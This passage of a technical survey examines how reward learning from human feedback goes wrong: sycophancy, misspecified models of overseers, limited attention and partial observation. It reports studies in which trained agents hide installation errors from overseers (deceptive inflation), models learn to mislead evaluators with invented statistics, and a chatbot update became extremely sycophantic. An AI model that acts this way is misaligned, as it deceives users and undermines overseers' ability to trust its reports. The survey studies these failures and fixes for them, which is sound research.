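So sycophancy increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Under light training, this happens when agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Under heavier training, a few answers with extreme rewards can determine which is larger. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.5, while 99 in 100 agreeing answers score 0 and the rest score 5. Correcting answers have the higher average, and training with λ = 5 makes the model slightly less sycophantic. With λ = 1, the rare high-scoring answers make it more sycophantic.

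The factor p · (1 − p) is small when the model nearly always gives one kind of answer, but heavy training can still change such a model a lot. Shapira and colleagues therefore understate the risk when they infer from this factor that a model confident in its own knowledge hardly changes. If a model initially agrees 1% of the time and agreeing answers score 0.4 higher, training with a λ of 0.5 raises the share to about 2%, while heavier training with a λ of 0.1 raises it to 36%.

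Shapira and colleagues relate the reward to labellers' preferences by taking every pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one and averaging the log odds that labellers prefer the agreeing one. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the labels, agreement gets the higher average reward exactly when this average is positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still get the lower average reward. If the log odds are 0.4 in nine pairings out of ten and −5 in the tenth, agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons, but the average is −0.14. Balancing the data across both sides of a dispute doesn't remove the bias, because labellers can favour agreement with whichever side the user is on.

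Labellers might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the effect of shared mistakes is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, but they did not test this.

They took factual questions and added either a user's hesitant wrong guess or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. Answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then sampled N answers to each prompt from an ordinary chatbot and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A version of the chatbot trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic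 than the version before RLHF.

The experiment is good evidence that the direction of the reward gap predicts which way optimisation moves a model. It is weaker evidence about overseers, because it did not examine the labels behind the reward models. A reward model may also favour a false answer because it lacks the information to identify the true one. Since the reward favoured correction on most prompts, optimisation often helps.

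Another drawback of picking the best of N answers is that only the order of their rewards matters. If half of all candidates are the longer, worse answer, the top-scoring answer of four is a longer one 94% of the time, whether the learned reward is higher for the longer answer by 0.4 or 0.004.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction, which subtracts λ · log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of agreeing answers when that quantity is positive. This holds agreement at its level before training and otherwise changes the trained model as little as possible. They proved this but did not test the correction, although Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty. The correction needs a reliable detector of agreement, and it applies only where the user's belief is false, so somebody has to know which beliefs are false. That is easy for trivia questions, but if the overseers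 share the user's mistake, nobody would know to apply the penalty.

### Which errors leave the ranking intact

Not every departure from the assumed model does this kind of harm. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which departures the standard models tolerate. They study demonstrations and assume unlimited data, so the learner knows the person's policy, meaning the probability of each action in each situation. A behavioural model is then a function that turns a reward into a policy. The person really follows one function, g, and the learner assumes another, f. The learner observes g(R*) and settles on a reward r̂ for which

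f(r̂) = g(R*).

The assumed model f is robust to misspecification with g if every reward the learner could infer by fitting f to behaviour produced by g is equivalent to the true reward R*. The definition also requires that the learner would infer an equivalent reward if f were correct, that f and g differ, and that g never produces behaviour that f rules out.

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. Two rewards meet the weaker standard if they have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one if they rank all policies in the same order. Suppose three answers are worth 1, 0.8 and 0, and the learner scores them 1, 0.6 and 0. The best answer is the same, so the weaker standard is met. A system that always gives the middle answer has a true average of 0.8 and a learned average of 0.6. A system that gives the best answer 70% of the time and the worst answer otherwise averages 0.7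 on both. The learned reward therefore scores the second system higher, although the first is better. The stronger standard matters whenever a system cannot reach the optimum, as is usually the case.

A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no misspecification, even by the weaker standard. Optimal behaviour shows only which actions are best, so if a person sometimes takes a worse action, the learner will wrongly infer that this action is among the best.

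The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates more kinds of error. For demonstrations, the reward in its formula is the value of taking an action and then acting optimally. Skalse and Abate assume that the person has some chance of taking every action, and prove that the model recovers the right optimal policies if and only if the person's most likely actions in every situation are exactly the best ones. For this result, the remaining probability can be divided among the other actions in any way. The model recovers the whole ordering of policies only if the person is also Boltzmann-rational and the learner is wrong about nothing but β.

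| How the person differs from the assumed Boltzmann model | Right optimal policies? | Right ordering of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| A different β | Yes | Yes |
| Likeliest actions are exactly the best ones, but other probabilities differ | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Likeliest action is sometimes not a best one | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| A different discount rate or different dynamics | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

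The same reasoning applies to the two answers of different length. If the overseer's pull toward longer answers is 0.2 per 100 words, the overseer is more likely to choose the worse answer, so the learner ranks it first. With a pull of 0.05 per 100 words, the overseer would still choose the short answer 55% of the time, and the learner would correctly rank it first. However, the learned gap between the two answers would be half its true size, which can reverse comparisons with other answers.

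The condition for recovering the optimal policies allows for a lot of noise, but it must hold in every situation. An overseer who usually prefers the better option on most questions, but not on those where they miss something important, does not meet it.

### Wrong discount rates and wrong dynamics

In the most surprising result in the table (last row), Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models is robust to an error in either the discount factor or the dynamics. The discount factor sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later, and the dynamics describe how actions lead to outcomes.

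A traveller can go straight to a destination, for a reward of 1, or stop on the way. One possible reward function gives 0 for stopping, and another gives −36 immediately and 40 one step later. If her discount factor is 0.9, she values the later 40 at 36, so stopping is worth 0 under both functions and she goes straight to the destination either way. No amount of observation could show which reward function is hers. If her discount factor is 0.95, the later 40 is worth 38, so under the second function stopping is worth 2 and she prefers it to going straight.

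A smaller error in the discount factor can cause the same reversal if the payments are larger. For example, with factors of 0.9 and 0.901, a cost of 1,800 and a payment of 2,000 would cause it.

Errors about dynamics work similarly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a slippery grid on which a step right moves the person straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 on the slippery grid, so they give the person the same incentive to step right. On a grid without slipping, a step right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

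How much harm a wrongly inferred reward does depends on how the designer uses it. If the system plans in the same environment with the same wrong discount factor that the learner assumed, the two errors cancel, because the person's most likely actions are optimal for the inferred reward under that factor. If the person mostly chose well, the system would therefore choose well too.

The errors no longer cancel if the designer uses the learned reward in a new environment, and being able to do that is a main reason to learn a reward instead of copying behaviour. Cancelling also doesn't help if the person's discounting was itself a mistake, as it was for the myopic people Ghosal and colleagues simulated, because the system then repeats the mistake.

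Even a learner with a perfect model of the person may infer a reward that is unsuitable in a new environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that none of the standard models can guarantee a suitable reward once the dynamics or the discount factor change, because rewards that fit the person's behaviour equally well in the first environment can favour different behaviour in the second.

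These results concern exact equivalence, a strict test that a learned reward fails whether it gets one minor comparison wrong or reverses the whole ordering. In their first paper, Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct ordering, but left the question open. Their later results show that it does not always do so.

Skalse and Abate use a distance between rewards that runs from 0, when two rewards order all policies in the same way, to 1, when they order them in opposite ways. It ignores differences that never affect the ordering, including differences in scale. If the distance is small, optimising one reward is guaranteed to lose little by the standard of the other. A wrong β does no harm by this measure. But for any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, there is no guarantee that the learned reward will be closer than 0.5 to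 the true one, and unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

Skalse and Abate also considered small errors of any kind in the person's policy. Suppose one person picks A over B 50.1% of the time, and another picks it 49.9% of the time. They behave almost identically, but their orderings are opposite, and because the distance measure ignores scale, it puts them as far apart as possible. Skalse and Abate show that excluding people who hardly care, by requiring the reward to have a minimum size, does not solve this in general. A reward can look large while almost all of it consists of amounts that cancel, like the 36 and the 40.

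### When a small modelling error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether more accurate models of people lead to more accurate learned rewards. They measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person, which is the average, over the person's choices, of the logarithm of the ratio of the person's probability for the chosen action to the model's. It is zero when the model matches the person. They measure the reward's error as the squared distance between its true and learned parameters.

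Their first theorem shows that a small error in the assumed model of a person can lead to a large error in the learned reward. For any set of demonstrations in a task with continuous actions, and any tolerance above zero, there is a possible person who stays within that tolerance of the assumed model in every situation and whose most likely actions are the ones in the data. Yet the squared error between that person's true reward and the learned one is more than half of the largest that the range of parameters allows.

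A small example shows how to construct such a person. Someone picks a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers are better if the reward's parameter is near 0, and high numbers if it is near 1. The learner sees a single choice, the number 1, and infers a parameter near 1. The parameter is actually near 0, but the person is a billion times more likely than the model implies to pick from a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, the person still hardly ever picks from it, so their overall behaviour stays close to the model.

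Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and they are right about this construction. The bias has to affect exactly the actions that the learner recorded, and those actions are unrepresentative of what the person does. The construction also requires a continuous range of actions, because the likeliest option in a short list cannot also be rare.

Their second theorem gives a guarantee:

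average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence of the model.

Hong and colleagues' result requires both the person and the model to be strongly log-concave. That is, the logarithm of the probability of any choice must curve downwards everywhere as the reward's parameters vary, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, once a rising reward for chocolate has made someone prefer chocolate to vanilla, raising it further never makes them switch back. Many biases satisfy this condition, but some sensible behaviour does not. For example, Hong and colleagues describe a small grid on which moving up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

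The pair of answers in which length adds 0.8 to the log odds satisfies the condition, but the learner still ranks the two answers incorrectly. The longer answer's true advantage is −0.4, and the learner estimates it as +0.4, a squared error of 0.64. The overseer picks the longer answer 60% of the time where the unbiased model predicts 40%, a divergence of only about 0.08. If the advantage could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, c is about 0.12, and the theorem limits the squared error to about 1.3, so the actual error is within the limit. A bound on the reward error guarantees the correct ranking only if the bound is smaller than the reward differences that matter.

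Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that particular biases can cause, but these bounds are loose. For example, with five actions, a maximum reward of 3, and a person whose discount factor is 0.97 when the model assumes 0.98, their formula gives a bound of 500. In their gridworlds, the unknown parameter lies between 1 and 4, so the squared error cannot exceed 9.

The experiments are therefore the better evidence. In three gridworlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or a nearer stopping place worth 1. Some squares were lava, which trapped anyone who entered, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The learner had to infer what the goal was worth. Hong and colleagues made the simulated people either underestimate the chance of an unintended move or discount the future too heavily.

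Further tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how the player flew. Some simulated players misjudged the power of the engines, and others had not finished learning the game. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward rose gradually with the divergence.

Hong and colleagues had ten people, including colleagues at Berkeley, play a version of Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled flights and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the learner models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play in different proportions. The error in the inferred position shrank as the share of the imitation policy in the model increased.

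This was a fairly easy test because only one number was unknown, pooling ten people averages out individual habits, and each model in the series lay directly between optimal play and how people actually played. Researchers improving a real model might fix one bias but leave another that it had been offsetting, which could make the learned reward worse before it gets better.

### Exact equivalence and bounded error

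The first paper by Skalse and Abate does not conflict with these findings, because it is about whether the learned reward is exactly equivalent to the true one, while Hong and colleagues measure how far apart the two are. A learned reward that is slightly wrong is not equivalent to the true one, but it is still close by Hong and colleagues' measure.

This doesn't explain the later results, which also use a distance and still allow very large errors. Part of the difference comes from which distance is used. Skalse and Abate object that the distance between two rewards' parameters is a poor predictor of how differently a system will behave under them. Multiplying a reward by a thousand moves its parameters a long way without changing any ranking. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs have parameters that are close together, yet they produce opposite rankings.

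The larger difference is in which rewards the learner may consider. Skalse and Abate allow any reward and look for the worst one that fits the data. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward, and their learners already know everything about it except one number. A learner that knows every reward on the journey except the value of the destination cannot suppose that stopping carries a penalty of 36 and a reward of 40. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could restore some robustness if the true reward is still among them.

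A designer who wants that protection must know a lot about R* in advance, which is realistic for a landing pad but much less so for a helpful answer. A reward model built from a large language model can represent a vast range of rewards, so we can conclude little about it from the guarantee for a single unknown number. Its training may well steer it away from contrived rewards with huge values that cancel, but a bias towards length or agreement is not contrived, and the model can represent it easily. If a designer prevented the model from using length, it would probably reward things that correlate with length instead, such as the number of examples, and it could also lose a real preference for thoroughness.

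## What if the overseer cannot see or notice what matters?

Besides being swayed by irrelevant features such as an answer's length, overseers can miss features that matter. Suppose they compare two pairs of programs and pick the better program 52.5% of the time in each pair. In the first pair, the better program just has slightly clearer variable names. In the second, the worse program has a security hole that exposes the user's files, and hardly any of the overseers find it. The Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs the same tiny difference in reward because, under the model, overseers split nearly evenly only when the options are nearly equal in value.

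In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) calls the comparison of variable names "hard because close" and the comparison with the security hole "hard because hidden". Subtle misbehaviour by an AI system would mostly be of the hidden kind, so a learner that mistakes hidden differences for small ones will underrate the differences that matter most for safety.

### Attention as a cost

Xing starts from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people decide how closely to look by weighing the benefit against the effort. Suppose an overseer has to choose between A and B, and some evidence ω, such as the code itself, determines the payoff u(a, ω) of picking option a. The overseer adopts a rule π(a | ω), the probability of picking a when the evidence is ω. The best rule maximises

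average payoff − κ · I,

where κ is the price of information and I measures how much the choice depends on the evidence. Precisely, I is the average of log(π(a | ω)/π̄(a)), where π̄(a) is how often the overseer picks a overall. Somebody who never looks picks A equally often whatever the evidence is, so I is zero and they pay nothing.

Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to one, shows that

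u(a, ω) − κ · log(π(a | ω)/π̄(a))

must be the same for both options. Rearranging gives

log odds of A = log(π̄(A)/π̄(B)) + (u(A, ω) − u(B, ω))/κ.

This is the Boltzmann-rational model with an added term for the overseer's general leaning, and β equals 1/κ. If finding the relevant facts takes ten times as much effort, β is a tenth as large.

The derivation works only if the overseer sometimes picks each option. If security holes are rare enough and hard enough to find, the best rule may be never to look, and the overseer then picks the nicer-looking program every time. The formula also describes choices under one particular state of the evidence, not the average over all of them. For these reasons Xing treats the derivation as motivation, and simply assumes that for each question

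log odds = default + β × true difference.

The default covers habit, order and formatting, and β can vary from question to question. If the default is zero, a true difference of 0.1 with a β of 1 gives log odds of 0.1, as does a true difference of 10 with a β of 0.01. Both produce the 52.5% in the two pairs of programs.

Choice frequencies alone can't separate the two cases. If the defaults are unknown, every reward is consistent with the data, which is an instance of the general difficulty of separating values from biases. Even if all the defaults are zero, any reward that puts each pair in the observed order will fit, given suitable values of β, so we can learn from the labels which option is better but not by how much.

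### When no reward fits

If β is the same for every question and the defaults are zero, the learner recovers the true reward up to scale. If β varies, there may be no reward that reproduces the overseers' choices.

By Xing's test, some reward fits all the choice frequencies exactly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If a reward fits, each option's score appears in the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so the scores cancel. Conversely, if every loop adds up to zero, all paths between two options give the same total, so one can set one option's score to zero and find the others by adding log odds along any path. The test is I. J. Good's rule about multiplying odds, written in logarithms, and like that rule it cannot detect a consistent bias towards length.

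Xing's example of a failure has three options, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A could be a dense technical answer, and B and C plain ones. Overseers can easily compare B with C but struggle to compare either with A. ε is a small positive number.

| Comparison | True difference | β | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε |

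In every pair, most overseers choose the better answer. But the loop from A to B to C and back to A adds up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no reward fits, and the learner settles for the closest one. When the log odds are small, fitting the Bradley–Terry model is approximately a least-squares problem. With equal numbers of labels for each pair and C's score fixed at zero, the learner chooses scores a and b to minimise

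(a − b − ε)² + (a − ε)² + (b − 5ε)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε, so a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3. The learned reward is therefore higher for B than for A, although A is the best answer and most overseers prefer it to B. B scores higher because it beats C by a wide margin, while A wins only narrowly.

The reversal also occurs when the log odds are larger. If ε is 0.4, overseers prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. The exact fit then scores A at 0.98 and B at 1.11.

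The outcome also depends on how often the designer asks about each pair. In the small-ε case, the learner ranks A first if the comparison of A with B gets more than twice as many labels as each of the others. Two designers with the same overseers could therefore train their systems towards different answers only because they sampled the pairs differently.

### More labels or more attention

Suppose the designer only wants to know which of two options is better. The default is zero, β is known, and the true difference is either δ or −δ. Xing proves that any method with at most a probability α of getting this wrong needs at least

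n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

labels. For a difference of 1 and a 5% chance of error, that is 324 labels when β is 0.1 and 32,400 when β is 0.01. (A simple majority vote needs about three times as many.) If β is zero, no number of labels is enough. The square comes from the way noise averages out. A small β moves the choice probability away from one half by about βδ/4, and the noise in an observed frequency shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels.

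This gives a rough rule for using a fixed amount of overseer time. Doubling the time spent on each judgment halves the number of labels, so it helps only if it raises β by more than about 40%. If almost nobody finds a flaw in one minute but most people find it in ten, slower judgments are clearly better.

The result also causes problems for learners that choose their own questions. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, a label is most informative about the difference in reward when the overseer is equally likely to choose either option, so the learner has reason to ask about such pairs. But if the split is even because nobody notices the difference, each label is random, and the learner may waste a large share of its questions on these pairs.

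Xing suggests recording how long people take to decide, and tests the idea on an existing dataset in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Some people were much more reliable than others, with fitted β ranging from 0.45 to 2.70. A single choice carried almost no information about how much closer one bar was than the other, but decision times carried some. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

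This will probably help less with hidden flaws than Xing hopes. People could see the angles of the bars, and a large difference made the choice easier. But a serious security hole will not make a reviewer decide faster if the reviewer has not noticed it.

### Loops in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The dataset had 57,477 comparisons among 64 models. After dropping ties and keeping only pairs with at least 100 votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Xing measured the share of the variation in log odds that no set of scores, one per model, could reproduce.

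That share was 4.2%. Chance alone produces some loops, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets in which the Bradley–Terry model was exactly right. The share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and rarely reached 4.2% (p = 0.008). The votes therefore don't quite fit a single score per model, though the misfit is small.

Xing notes that this does not establish limited attention as the cause. The votes combine many people and many kinds of prompt, and mixing groups with different preferences can create loops even if everyone pays full attention. The website also chose which models to compare. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened (p = 0.06). The excess was largest for coding prompts, as the attention theory would predict, but there was none for mathematical prompts, where mistakes can be just as hard to spot. Neither breakdown had enough votes to be conclusive.

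### Judging from a partial view

In Xing's model, overseers could find the evidence if they looked hard enough. But an AI agent may do much of its work where the overseer cannot see it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an overseer who sees only a log of what the agent did. The overseer forms a belief about what happened, works out the average reward under that belief, and chooses between logs according to the Boltzmann formula. Apart from the missing information, the overseer is as rational as the standard model requires.

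A learner that assumes the overseer saw everything will infer how good the work looks, not how good it is. For an agent's policy π, let J(π) be its true average reward and J_obs(π) the average reward as it appears to the overseer. Let E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) be the average amounts by which the overseer overestimates and underestimates what happened. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Standard training maximises J_obs. Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, each relative to a reference policy, usually the truly best one.

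- **Deceptive inflation**: J_obs and E⁺ are both higher. The agent looks better, and the overseer overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification**: J and E⁻ are both lower. The agent gives up real value to keep the overseer from underestimating it.

Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who meets with an advisor for one hour a week. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan the next steps. Spending the whole hour on the report would leave the advisor better informed about past work but leave no time to plan.

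They prove that the trained policy must show at least one of these faults if three conditions hold: the same events always produce the same log, the trained policy looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy does not look best. The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. This means that E⁺ is higher, which makes it deceptive inflation, or E⁻ is lower, which makes it overjustification, or both. "Deceptive" does not imply intent here, since the definition mentions only what the overseer believes and how the agent scores.

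One of their examples shows both faults. An agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 in reward, and may now try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics card for computing. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, which subtracts a further 1 if the installation fails, because the user then doesn't know about the failure. If the agent stops after the driver, or tries CUDA and fails with the error messages suppressed, the overseer sees only the driver in the log and has to guess which happened.

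Suppose the installation works half the time and the overseer, on seeing such a log, thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely. A hidden failure is worth −5 in total and stopping is worth 1, so the overseer values the log at −2. The table compares this with a case in which the installation works 10% of the time and the overseer thinks a hidden failure is 90% likely.

| Chance of success | Suspicion | Agent's policy | True value | Value to the overseer |
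|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Install openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 50% | Install, hiding errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 50% | Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 10% | 90% | Install openly | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | 90% | Install, hiding errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| 10% | 90% | Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −4.4 |

When the installation works half the time, the agent should install openly, but training favours hiding errors, which is called deceptive inflation. The open installation would look better to the overseer only if they were more than 83% confident that a failure had been hidden.

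Suspicion also causes problems, though. When the installation rarely works, the agent should stop, but a suspicious overseer reads the short log as a probable cover-up. Training then favours an open attempt that nearly always fails, a behaviour called overjustification, because the log shows that the agent hid nothing.

In these examples, the overseer's suspicion stays fixed while the agent learns. Lang and colleagues show that an overseer who knew the agent's policy exactly, and reasoned perfectly, would not be fooled on average. Once the agent always hides its failures, a log with only the driver always means a failure, and an overseer who understood this would stop rewarding it. Real overseers might catch on over several rounds of training, but only if they sometimes find out what really happened. (Lang and colleagues also consider building the overseer's beliefs into the learner's model.)

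### An experiment with misled evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect with real people. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long stories and argue for each answer, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried one reward model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments and another based on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

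They then asked evaluators whether outputs from before and after training were correct, without telling them which were which. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each, and the ten students who judged programs had ten minutes.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
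| Questions: Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs: two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' outputs were hardly more correct than before. With two possible answers, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. In that row, errors also rose by more than approvals did, so the evaluators must have approved fewer correct answers as well as more wrong ones. Training on judgments of arguments seems to have made both correct and wrong answers harder to judge. Evaluators found invented statistics convincing, and the wrong programs became harder to read while passing the tests that evaluators wrote.

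The time limits applied only to this final evaluation. The people whose judgments trained the first reward model had no time limit, and the reward for programs came from automatic tests. So the experiment doesn't directly show what happens when developers train a model on hurried human judgments.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports a more serious problem in the code, which cut off the stories after a few hundred words. The paper estimates that this left the language model without enough information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward models never saw the stories at all, so they could only reward arguments for sounding right. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

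Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena-based reward, giving both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they restored the cuts but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or test the other two rewards. Wen and colleagues told them that the missing information was part of the design, since real evaluators can't read everything either, but did not mention this in the original paper.

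The critics have the stronger argument. Evaluators often lack the full text, but few developers would also hide it from the model, and hiding it removed the honest way to earn a high reward. The people in the study were still misled, so it is evidence that training against a judge who can't see the facts can produce answers that fool others. It is only weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF does this. The programming result is more convincing because the cuts affected only about a third of the prompts, and the evaluators actually relied on simple tests.

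Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general risk, and note that it has already appeared in products trained on users' feedback. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful".

### Later evidence and possible fixes

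More recent work shows more clearly how optimisation can lead to falsehoods. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained language models with a reward based only on shifting a listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, the number of invented claims on one test set rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. This is what one would expect from an overseer who can't check any claims, and one who can check some of them would create less pressure to invent them.

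People can also accept wrong answers without any such training. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people accepted more answers when they saw the AI's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was very high when the explanation only supported the answer, and lowest when it gave points for and against.

One possible fix is to tell the model during training how good the evaluator is. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, had a model check simple sums, with a reward that gave it credit for agreeing with the user even when the user was wrong. Each training prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When tested with prompts that described an evaluator who could not be swayed, the model endorsed 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without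 these descriptions, though three of the nine training runs failed to learn the distinction. The method needs a designer who knows how unreliable each piece of feedback is. In this experiment the designers had set the unreliability themselves, but when flaws are hidden from the overseer, the overseer's choices don't reveal it.

Another option is to show more of the agent's work to a person or system that can judge it. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a second AI system to read everything an agent did and report any deception. A verifier checks each report, and the agent loses reward if the verifier confirms it. On small models, this beat the best alternative by 26% at reducing deception in role-playing tasks. They prove that honesty is the agent's best strategy if the penalty is large enough and the verifier's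 average error on any report is less than half the reward for a correct report. The limit on the verifier's error has to hold for every report, including reports about flaws the verifier finds hard to recognise.

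## Can the overseer's biases be inferred from behaviour?

A designer who knew exactly how an overseer errs could correct for those errors. Nobody has a full list of human biases, but a learner might be able to infer a person's values and errors together from their behaviour. Suppose an overseer keeps picking long answers over short ones but writes only short answers. A learner that fits both a reward and a pattern of mistakes might conclude that length sways this person's judgment even though they don't value it. With enough behaviour to learn from, the designer might not need any prior knowledge of human psychology.

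### Many explanations of one choice

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a person's biases cannot be inferred from behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The learner sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to recover both R and p.

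Take an overseer who always picks a long answer over a short one. Here are four explanations.

| Planner | Reward of long answer | Reward of short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
| Picks the long answer whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the long answer unless the short one is better by 2 or more | 0 | 1 |

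All four explanations predict the same choice, but they have different implications for what an AI system should do. It should write long answers if the overseer is fully rational (top row) and short ones if the overseer is fully anti-rational (the row below). Short answers are also right for the biased overseer in the bottom row, but only because this overseer is choosing wrongly. Wherever an overseer chooses well, a system that assumes anti-rationality will favour the worse answer.

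More data doesn't help, because any behaviour is compatible with any reward if the planner ignores the reward and just produces that behaviour. This holds even if the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, as Mindermann and Armstrong assume. Xing's result that any reward fits the choice frequencies when the defaults are unknown is a special case. A system that can't rule out any reward also can't protect itself by acting cautiously. If two options can each be worth anything from −1 to 1, choosing the wrong one can lose up to 2. Tossing a coin limits the average loss to 1, and no other policy guarantees less.

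When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a program for any planner and reward that fit the behaviour, two short extra instructions are enough to build the fully rational explanation. The first runs the planner on the reward to get the behaviour, and the second assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational explanation and the one that ignores rewards are just as easy to build, so none of the three can be much more complex than the simplest explanation that fits.

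The intended explanation also has a mirror image that is about equally complex, which reverses the sign of the reward and has the planner reverse it back. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so even small differences in length matter. But a program that picks the smallest number is as short as one that picks the largest, so the prior does not favour the intended version.

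The proof requires a programming language that can express these operations briefly, as ordinary languages can. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the intended explanation is much more complex than the three simple ones. It would have to include, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They support the conjecture with evidence that judgments of rationality differ between cultures and can change with the order of the questions. Even if the conjecture is false, the mirror-image explanation remains possible, and a system that adopted it would pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

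### Why a perfect prediction is not enough

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano had already asked how to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He considered this problem wide open.

Machine learning usually improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a chess novice plays like a novice. To play better on the novice's behalf, a system has to know which moves were mistakes. He therefore calls the model of errors "the main affair". He expects writing one down to be about as hard as writing a complete model of human behaviour, and improving predictive accuracy doesn't show which parts of the behaviour to discard.

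He also doubts that the question always has an answer. People's decisions come from many interacting processes, and the best single answer to what the brain optimises may be reproductive success, which is not what anyone means by their values. The same doubt applies to R*, because a person might reach different conclusions depending on how they reflect.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people act more or less rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right. The exception doesn't cover tasks like designing a city.

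### Learning biases with a neural network

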